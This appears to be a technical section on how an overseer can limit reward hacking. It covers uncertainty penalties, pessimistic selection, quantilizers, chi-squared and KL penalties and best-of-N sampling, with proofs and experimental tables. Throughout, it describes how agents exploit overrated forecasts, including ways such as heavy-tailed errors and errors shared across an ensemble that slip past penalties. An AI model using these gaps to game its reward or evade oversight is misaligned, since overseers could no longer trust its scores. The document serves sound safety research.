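Disagreement is one way to estimate how uncertain a forecast is. Let u(a) be any such estimate for action a, and suppose the overseer can find a λ large enough that no forecast is wrong by more than λu(a). The lower confidence bound, f(a) − λu(a), is then the lowest value the action could have.

Let c be the action with the highest lower confidence bound and b the best action. Then

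v_c ≥ f_c − λu_c ≥ f_b − λu_b ≥ v_b − 2λu_b.

The first step holds because no action is worth less than its lower bound, and the second because c has the highest one. The third holds because the forecast for b is at most λu_b too low. Rearranged, this gives

regret ≤ 2λu_b.

The regret depends only on how well the overseer understands the best action. Misjudging the other actions, however badly, doesn't increase the regret as long as the overseer knows how uncertain it is about them.

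If the agent takes the action with the highest forecast instead, the same reasoning gives only

regret ≤ λu_b + λu_c.

Now the uncertainty about the chosen action counts too, and the agent tends to choose actions with a large u_c because their forecasts can be furthest above their true values. In the booking example, suppose the overseer knows that its forecast is within 5 points for "Book" and within 20 for the outside service. The lower bounds are 71 and 64, so the agent clicks "Book". Since "Book" is the best action, the first guarantee limits the regret to 10 points, and the actual regret is zero. If the agent follows the highest forecast, the guarantee allows a regret of up to 25 points, and the actual regret is 10. But the overseer doesn't know which action is best. Given its uncertainty, the outside service could be worth as much as 104 and "Book" as little as 71, so the regret from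 clicking "Book" could be up to 33 points.

The first step of the proof also shows that the chosen action is worth at least its lower bound. If the overseer reports that bound as its forecast, it will never be disappointed, though the forecast will often be too low.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give this proof in a footnote and describe the result as folklore. They also cite a more general version by Buckman and colleagues, in which any action i can take the place of the best one:

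regret ≤ (v_b − v_i) + 2λu_i.

The agent therefore does nearly as well as any good action that the overseer understands well, even if the very best action is unfamiliar.

λ is hard to choose. If errors are normal and u is their standard deviation, Xiao and colleagues' formula for covering all N actions with probability 1 − ε is λ = √(2 log(N/ε)). For 95% confidence, this is about 3.5 with 20 actions and 4.5 with 1,000. A smaller penalty loses the guarantee but may still work well on average. In the earlier example with ten familiar actions (noise 0.5) and ten unfamiliar ones (noise 2), choosing the highest forecast gave an average value of 0.86. Subtracting one standard deviation of noise from each forecast raises this to about 1.2, and subtracting two raises it to about 1.4, roughly what shrinkage achieves.

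Shrinkage and a lower confidence bound can still treat the same action very differently. Shrinkage moves an uncertain forecast towards the prior mean but never past it, whereas a lower confidence bound can rank an ordinary but unfamiliar action below nearly all the others.

### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

The most developed theory of lower confidence bounds comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm has to learn from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, divide the resulting regret into its sources. For a single choice, their result is the earlier inequality,

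regret ≤ e_c − e_b.

They call the first term the spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the error e_c and the choice of c. The second term is the intrinsic uncertainty.

The spurious correlation can be especially large if the records contain some action only once. Subtracting a penalty at least as large as the possible error ensures that the adjusted estimate for the chosen action is not too high. This removes the spurious correlation and leaves only the uncertainty about the best action.

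Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it does the following:

1. Estimate the reward for each action plus the value of the situation that follows.
2. Subtract a penalty for the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. Limit the result to the range of possible values.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the value of the current situation when estimating the step before.

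If the penalties are large enough, the regret is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take. The records need to cover that path well but can be sparse elsewhere. If rewards and transitions are linear in known features and K recorded attempts cover the path adequately, the regret falls in proportion to 1/√K.

MONA doesn't need the backward pass, because the overseer forecasts long-run value at each step. But if developers train the overseer on its own highest forecasts at later steps, the penalty in step 2 could keep overestimates from building up the way they do in Q-learning.

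Algorithms that can try new actions often add a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty. The penalty used by Jin and colleagues is this bonus with its sign changed. Optimism works for these algorithms because trying an overrated action soon corrects the estimate. An overseer that never sees outcomes during training, like an offline algorithm, can't correct its estimates this way, so a penalty makes more sense for it.

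### Pessimism is not always the best policy

Jin and colleagues show that in the linear case, no method can do much better than theirs in the worst case. It would be easy to conclude that pessimism is the only sensible approach, but Xiao and colleagues prove otherwise. They consider a single choice among k actions, where the records contain n_i results for action i, and they study every rule that chooses the highest value of

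average result + α/√n_i.

A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, α = 0 picks the action with the highest average, and a positive α favours uncertain actions. As long as α is not too large in either direction, the worst-case regret is at most proportional to √(log(k/ε)/n_min), where n_min is the number of results for the least-tested action and ε is a small error probability. This is within a logarithmic factor of the best any rule can achieve, so optimistic and pessimistic rules do about equally well in the worst case.

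The rules do behave differently on particular problems. Suppose the records cover some actions thoroughly and others hardly at all. Pessimism works well if at least one of the well-tested actions is good. Optimism works well if there is a good action and every action worse than it is well tested, because the agent can then rule those out. If the well-tested actions are all bad, a pessimistic agent picks one of them while an optimistic agent tries something better. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule, there is some problem where a different reasonable rule has far less regret.

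They still find two reasons to favour pessimism. The first is that its requirement is easier to meet. When they chose the well-tested actions at random, the upper bound on regret was lower for pessimism than for optimism with a probability of at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!,

where m is the number of well-tested actions. For five out of ten actions, this is 99.6%, though for one out of two it is only 50%. Their simulations of actual regret showed the same trend. The second reason is that the regret of pessimism stays roughly in line with how hard it is to estimate the best action's value. The other two rules can do far worse by this standard.

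Whether an overseer should be pessimistic therefore depends on how good the reference policy is. The overseer will usually know most about the actions that policy takes often, so a penalty for uncertainty favors those actions. This is fairly safe if the policy is already competent, because some of those actions will be good, but if the policy is poor, the penalty could keep the agent close to its poor behavior.

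### The caution experiment

An ensemble of large reward models is expensive, and its members may share errors. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty with one reward model and a small additional network. Their method, called caution, reverses a technique that rewards an exploring agent for finding situations it can't yet predict. It works as follows:

1. Generate ordinary responses from the language model. The method needs prompts for this but no ratings or correct answers.
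2. Run each response through the frozen reward model and record the activity in one of its internal layers.
3. Train the small network to predict that activity.
4. When choosing among new responses, measure the small network's squared prediction error for each one. A large error suggests that the response is unlike the ordinary ones.
5. Put the reward scores and the prediction errors on the same scale, subtract a multiple of the error from the score, and choose the response with the highest result.

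Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, sampling up to 512 candidate responses per problem. They trained the small network only on responses to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then used it on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied, difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 512 candidates and, in brackets, the highest percentage at any number of candidates.

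| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented nearly all of the decline, and accuracy with 512 candidates was almost 10 points higher than with the reward model alone. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the combined score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% as the number of candidates grew. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response would have been much better there and, to a lesser extent, on MATH-500. Subtracting a penalty can't make up for a reward model that is a poor guide unless the penalty is large enough to outweigh the model's score.

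The size of the penalty mattered on GSM8K too. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's share of the combined score, from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only). They also tried replacing the reward model's internal activity with that of a network with random weights:

| Penalty's share | Accuracy with caution | Accuracy with a random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
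| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

Any share from 0.6 upwards worked well, so the method doesn't need precise tuning on this task. But a small penalty would have helped little, and the best share on BigBench-Hard was evidently different. Yu and colleagues expect less reliable reward models to need larger penalties, so the developer needs some idea of the reward model's reliability beforehand. The comparison with the random network suggests that it helps to measure unfamiliarity using the reward model's own features.

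The small networks that best predicted the reward model's activity on ordinary responses also predicted it well on unusual ones, so they were less useful for telling the two apart.

The penalty measures how unusual a response is, which need not match how wrong its score is, so it is not the kind of uncertainty estimate the regret bound requires. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first. Typical responses follow the required format, so some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

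Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting. There, the reward model is wrong only about unfamiliar features and accurate about familiar ones, which alone determine a response's true value. The proof therefore assumes that unfamiliar features never make a response better, which leaves out the main disadvantage of pessimism.

### What pessimism costs

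The most obvious drawback is that the agent passes over good actions that the overseer doesn't understand well. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar actions, a large penalty did no harm because both groups were equally good on average. If the unfamiliar actions are instead better by 2 on average, an agent that takes the highest forecast gets about 2.7. With a penalty of two standard deviations it gets about 2.4, and with the 3.5 standard deviations needed for 95% confidence it gets about 1.7. An overseer that knew the groups' averages could use shrinkage and lose almost nothing.

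A related trade-off appears when a developer wants statistical evidence that a new policy is better than the existing one. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) looks for the policy most likely to pass a statistical test against the existing one, using records of the existing policy's decisions. That policy is close to the existing one and makes a small improvement that the test is likely to confirm. Beyond that point, every increase in the expected improvement lowers the expected strength of the evidence, so a developer who insists on the strongest evidence will give up some of the possible improvement.

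Pessimism also trains the agent to prefer actions whose value the overseer can easily predict. Subtracting λu from the reward has the same effect on training as if the overseer always underrated the action by λu, even when the forecast was right. The agent then takes the action less often, so the overseer sees fewer outcomes that could reduce its uncertainty.

Penalizing uncertain forecasts can make the agent less willing to finish difficult tasks. Suppose finishing a difficult booking is worth 0.7 and handing it back to the user is worth 0.6. The overseer forecasts both correctly but is less sure about finishing, so it subtracts 0.2 from that forecast. The rewards are then 0.5 for finishing and 0.6 for handing back, and the agent learns to hand the task back. The overseer may want this preference when an action could do serious damage, but for a restaurant booking it is just a loss. It therefore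 seems sensible to use larger penalties where mistakes are harder to reverse.

The overseer should also penalize only its uncertainty about an action's average value. If a forecaster is quite sure that an action succeeds half the time, the unpredictability of each attempt is no reason to lower the forecast. A penalty based on how much outcomes vary would make the agent avoid risk even when the risky action is better on average.

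The most serious weakness is that the penalty misses confident errors shared across the ensemble. When the members wrongly agree that lists make a reply better, or that an advertisement is a booking confirmation, u is small. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that the uncertainty of an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to its actual error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from the same language model. Using that uncertainty to decide which examples people should label was no better than choosing at random.

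Selection makes this weakness worse, because choosing the action with the highest f − λu favours actions with an underestimated u as well as those with an overestimated f. An ensemble of five gives only a rough estimate of its members' disagreement. Even with independent normal errors, the measured standard deviation is less than half its true value for about 9% of actions. Among 100 candidates, about nine would therefore get less than half the penalty they should, and the agent is more likely to choose one of them. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, disagreement rose only slightly under the variance penalty and gold scores improved, so the agent had stayed among responses that the proxies scored accurately. But disagreement would also have stayed low if the agent had found an error common to all five proxies, and only a gold score or a real outcome could have revealed that error.

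## Limiting how hard the agent selects

An uncertainty penalty does not help when every forecaster confidently makes the same error. An overseer can limit the damage from such errors, without finding them or changing the forecasts, by restricting how far the agent may move from its reference policy. An action that the reference policy rarely takes then stays fairly rare, however high its forecast value.

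### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent of this kind, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as an alternative to maximizing agents, which can find unintended solutions when their objective leaves something out. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might do so even if that causes a crash.

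A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by forecast and samples from the top fraction q, choosing each action in proportion to how often the reference policy takes it. With q = 1, it behaves like the reference policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to always taking the action with the highest forecast.

Write π₀(a) for the reference policy's probability of action a, and π(a) for the quantilizer's. Actions in the top fraction have probability π₀(a)/q, and the rest have probability zero. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as common. If h(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

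Σ π(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(a) h(a).

The overseer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. If the reference policy clicks on a misleading advertisement once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will do so at most once in 1,000.

If forecasts are never too low, the quantilizer's bound on hidden costs also applies to forecast error. When the reference policy's actions are overrated by k on average, the quantilizer's are overrated by at most k/q on average. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other rule has a better guarantee in this case. The error might fall entirely on the action that a rule makes more common by the largest factor, so the guarantee depends on that factor. Among rules that keep it to at most 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest average forecast.

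The guarantee is much weaker if forecasts can also be too low, because underestimates of some actions can hide large overestimates of others in the average. If no forecast is too low by more than c, Carey's version of the bound becomes

(k + (1 − q)c)/q.

With k = 1 point and c = 20 points, this bound is 22 points for q = 0.5 and 190 points for q = 0.1, which is too large to be useful. If underestimates have no limit, knowing k guarantees nothing. The overseer can restore the factor 1/q by measuring the average size of the overestimates alone, without letting underestimates cancel them.

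Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games by training agents to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flawed score in all three games, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's real standard. But only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In the other two games, including the one where the guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The demonstrations were few and the agents copied them imperfectly, so this is weak evidence either way.

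### The same limit for best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling can select an action a only if it is among the N candidates, which happens with probability at most Nπ₀(a). The expected value of any non-negative cost function is therefore at most N times its expected value under π₀, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

For the same worst-case factor, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 selects somewhat better than best-of-16. In the equal-noise model with σ_e = σ_v, best-of-16 chooses actions worth 1.25σ_v more than average, compared with 1.39σ_v more for the quantilizer. The quantilizer requires a cutoff for the top sixteenth of forecasts, which the overseer can estimate from a large sample.

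These factors apply to a single choice. If harm requires two unusual actions in a row, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each step could make the harm 100 times as likely. The factors also multiply if developers repeatedly train an agent and adopt it as the new reference policy. After three rounds at q = 0.1, an action could be 1,000 times as common as it was under the original reference policy.

### Coverage and the average overestimate

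The factor 1/q depends on whichever action becomes more common by the largest factor. A different measure averages over the agent's actions:

C = Σ π(a) · π(a)/π₀(a).

Researchers call C the coverage coefficient, or just coverage. It equals 1 if the agent behaves like the reference policy and rises as the agent favours actions the reference policy rarely takes, so a higher C means worse coverage. A quantilizer has C = 1/q, and best-of-N has C = N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2.

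Let ε² be the mean squared forecast error over the reference policy's actions. The agent's average overestimate is

Σ π e = Σ √π₀ (π/π₀) · √π₀ e.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here those sums are Σ π²/π₀ = C and Σ π₀e² = ε², so

average overestimate ≤ √(C ε²).

This bound holds for any error distribution with a finite variance, even if the worst actions have the largest errors. For best-of-16 with a typical error of 10 points, the bound is about 29 points, while the actual overestimate in the earlier example with normal errors was 12.5. The bound is much closer to the actual overestimate when errors are rare and large. In the example where the overseer forecasts a value of 10 for the 1% of actions that are worthless, ε is 1. With 100 candidates, the bound is 7.1 and the actual overestimate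 is 6.3.

The same inequality can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that forecasts and true values have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. Measure the gains in forecast and true value in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [forecast gain − √((1 − r²)(C − 1))].

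The quantity C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty on this divergence. If the forecasts are normally distributed with a reliability of one half, r² is also one half. Best-of-4 then gains at least 0.32σ_v on average, however the errors relate to the true values. The lower bound for best-of-16 is negative, so the agent might do worse than the reference policy.

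### Why best-of-N eventually degrades

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can choose a language model's response using an imperfect reward model. They measure regret against a target policy, such as one that always answers correctly. If C* is the target's coverage and is at least 16, then for any method there is some problem on which its regret is at least

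¼ √(C* ε²).

More computation can't overcome this limit, because the scores don't contain enough information to tell the good responses from the overrated ones.

For best-of-N, with values from 0 to 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms, their upper bound on regret is

C*/N + ε√N.

The first term falls as N grows, because a good response is more likely to be among the candidates. The second, which comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, grows because the agent is more likely to choose an overrated response. With C* = 16 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest, at about 0.22, when N is roughly 220. The lower limit, also without its constant, is 0.04.

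Huang and colleagues prove that for some problems, regret grows roughly in proportion to ε√N, and that no choice of N makes the worst-case regret fall faster than ε^(2/3). This is because N controls both how many responses the agent considers and how strongly it selects among them. Best-of-N does much better if no response is much more likely under the target policy than under the reference policy.

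### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that sets these two things separately. It aims for the policy that maximizes

Σ π(a) f(a) − (β/2)(C − 1),

where β sets the strength of the chi-squared penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier t to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(a) = π₀(a) · max(0, (f(a) − t)/β).

Responses that score below the cutoff t have probability zero. Above it, the weight rises in a straight line with the score. The algorithm samples from this policy as follows:

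1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff t at which the weights, max(0, (f − t)/β), average 1.
3. Draw more responses one at a time. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first accepted response. If N draws all fail, return one more draw from the reference policy.

Step 3 is called rejection sampling. Suppose the reference policy in the booking example takes each of the four actions equally often, and β is 10 points. The cutoff is then 60, so "Book" (forecast 76) has a weight of 1.6 and the outside service (forecast 84) has a weight of 2.4. The highest possible forecast, 100, would have a weight of 4. Dividing by that maximum, the algorithm accepts "Book" 40% of the times it is drawn and the outside service 60% of the times it is drawn. It always rejects the other two actions. Its choices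 are worth 74 points on average, compared with 70 for always taking the highest forecast. If the forecasts had been exactly right, its choices would have averaged 3.2 points less than always taking the highest forecast.

The proof that the penalty limits regret is short. Let C_π be the coverage of the penalized policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, forecast errors can mislead the comparison with the target policy by at most ε√C* + ε√C_π. Since the penalized policy has the highest penalized score, the target's average forecast can exceed its own by at most (β/2)(C* − C_π). Finally, ε√C_π is at most (β/2)C_π + ε²/(2β). The terms in C_π cancel, leaving

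regret ≤ ε√C* + βC*/2 + ε²/(2β).

With β = ε/√C*, this equals 2ε√C*, which is within a factor of eight of the lower limit. Sampling only approximates the ideal policy, so the algorithm's guarantee has larger constants than the ideal policy's. For a fixed β, drawing more responses never weakens the algorithm's guarantee. Choosing the best β requires knowing ε and C*, which an overseer can only estimate.

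Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N became less accurate on GSM8K as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism kept improving. The next table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-8,192.

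| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also gives it an advantage, because the researchers report its result for the best β while keeping N fixed for best-of-N. They suspect that best-of-N does well here because each answer is either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts nearly optimal results. The experiments are better evidence that InferenceTimePessimism prevents a collapse than that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

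### The usual KL penalty

Developers of language models more often penalize the KL divergence, which leads to the exponential policy π ∝ π₀ exp(f/β). The two penalties differ most for rare actions with very high forecasts. Suppose forecasts run from 0 to 1, β is 0.1, and the reference policy takes some action once in 10,000 times. With the chi-squared penalty, the action can become at most 11 times as common, or 0.11% of choices. With the KL penalty, it could reach 69% of choices if its forecast were 1 and all the others were 0. The same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, but as β falls, the largest possible weight grows in proportion to 1/β with the chi-squared penalty and exponentially in 1/β with the KL penalty.

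Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. The agent can behave almost exactly like the reference policy but very occasionally take an action whose value is enormously overestimated. The table shows their construction for errors that follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. In each row, the agent moves a small share of its choices to actions whose errors exceed a threshold.

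| Error threshold | Share of choices | Average overestimate | KL divergence | Coverage C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.081 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 910 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.0017 | 9,100 |

The KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the average overestimate stays the same. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same overestimate would require a KL divergence of at least 1.1. Kwa and colleagues show that the average forecast can rise without limit as the KL divergence approaches zero, while the true value gets no better than the reference policy's. A chi-squared penalty would discourage these policies, because C grows tenfold from one row to the next.

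Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if errors and true values are instead light-tailed and independent, and true values have no upper limit. They tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for text that the larger model scored highly, they found only very improbable sequences. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They could not search every sequence, and errors in real reward models are probably not independent of true value, so they don't conclude that current training works because of the KL penalty.

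The heavy-tail result matters less when the overseer forecasts a probability of success. If forecasts and true values both lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that training can raise the average overestimate by at most √(2 × KL), so a KL divergence of 0.005 allows an increase of at most 0.1. But limiting the range of a reward can cause other problems. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a bounded reward would have no reason to care about the size of very large losses.

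*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies training on a fixed set of human preferences. It argues that KL penalties are too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in what it learns from those preferences. With a chi-squared penalty, which is a form of pessimism, the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover one good policy. Methods without this kind of pessimism generally need data that cover every policy the model might adopt.

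For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend applying the chi-squared penalty to how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there. Penalizing only its choices within each situation can miss small changes in those choices that lead to very different situations. Penalizing visits gave better true results in all four of their tests, which were simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and the training of a language model. The chi-squared version was usually less sensitive than the KL version to how strongly the penalty was applied. However, penalizing visits would be awkward to combine with MONA, because the reward for one step would depend on where later steps lead.

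### What a limit costs

All these guarantees are relative to the reference policy, so that policy has to be acceptable. If it causes serious harm in one task in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do so in one task in ten. The overseer also has to estimate ε from outcomes of the reference policy's actions. Rare, large errors can account for most of ε², and a small sample will often miss them.

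A limit restricts good discoveries as much as errors. If the reference policy finds an excellent way to book a table once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will use it at most once in 1,000, even if the overseer is certain that it works. Yu and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism "overly conservative in practice" because it holds back better responses that are only slightly unusual. Their own method, caution, is meant to avoid this but has no comparable guarantee.

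An overseer could loosen the limit for kinds of action that it has tested and keep it tight elsewhere. It could also improve the reference policy, for instance by training it on demonstrations of the better booking method. The agent can then use the method often without moving far from the reference policy.

One small experiment suggests that staying close to a reference policy at first can make later training worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model at three levels of closeness to the reference policy, without varying any uncertainty penalty, and then optimized each version against an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of cumulative reward hacking rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the first stage became stricter. However, it counted only the moments when the reward score had grown by more than true accuracy, and most of the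 time the score had grown by less.
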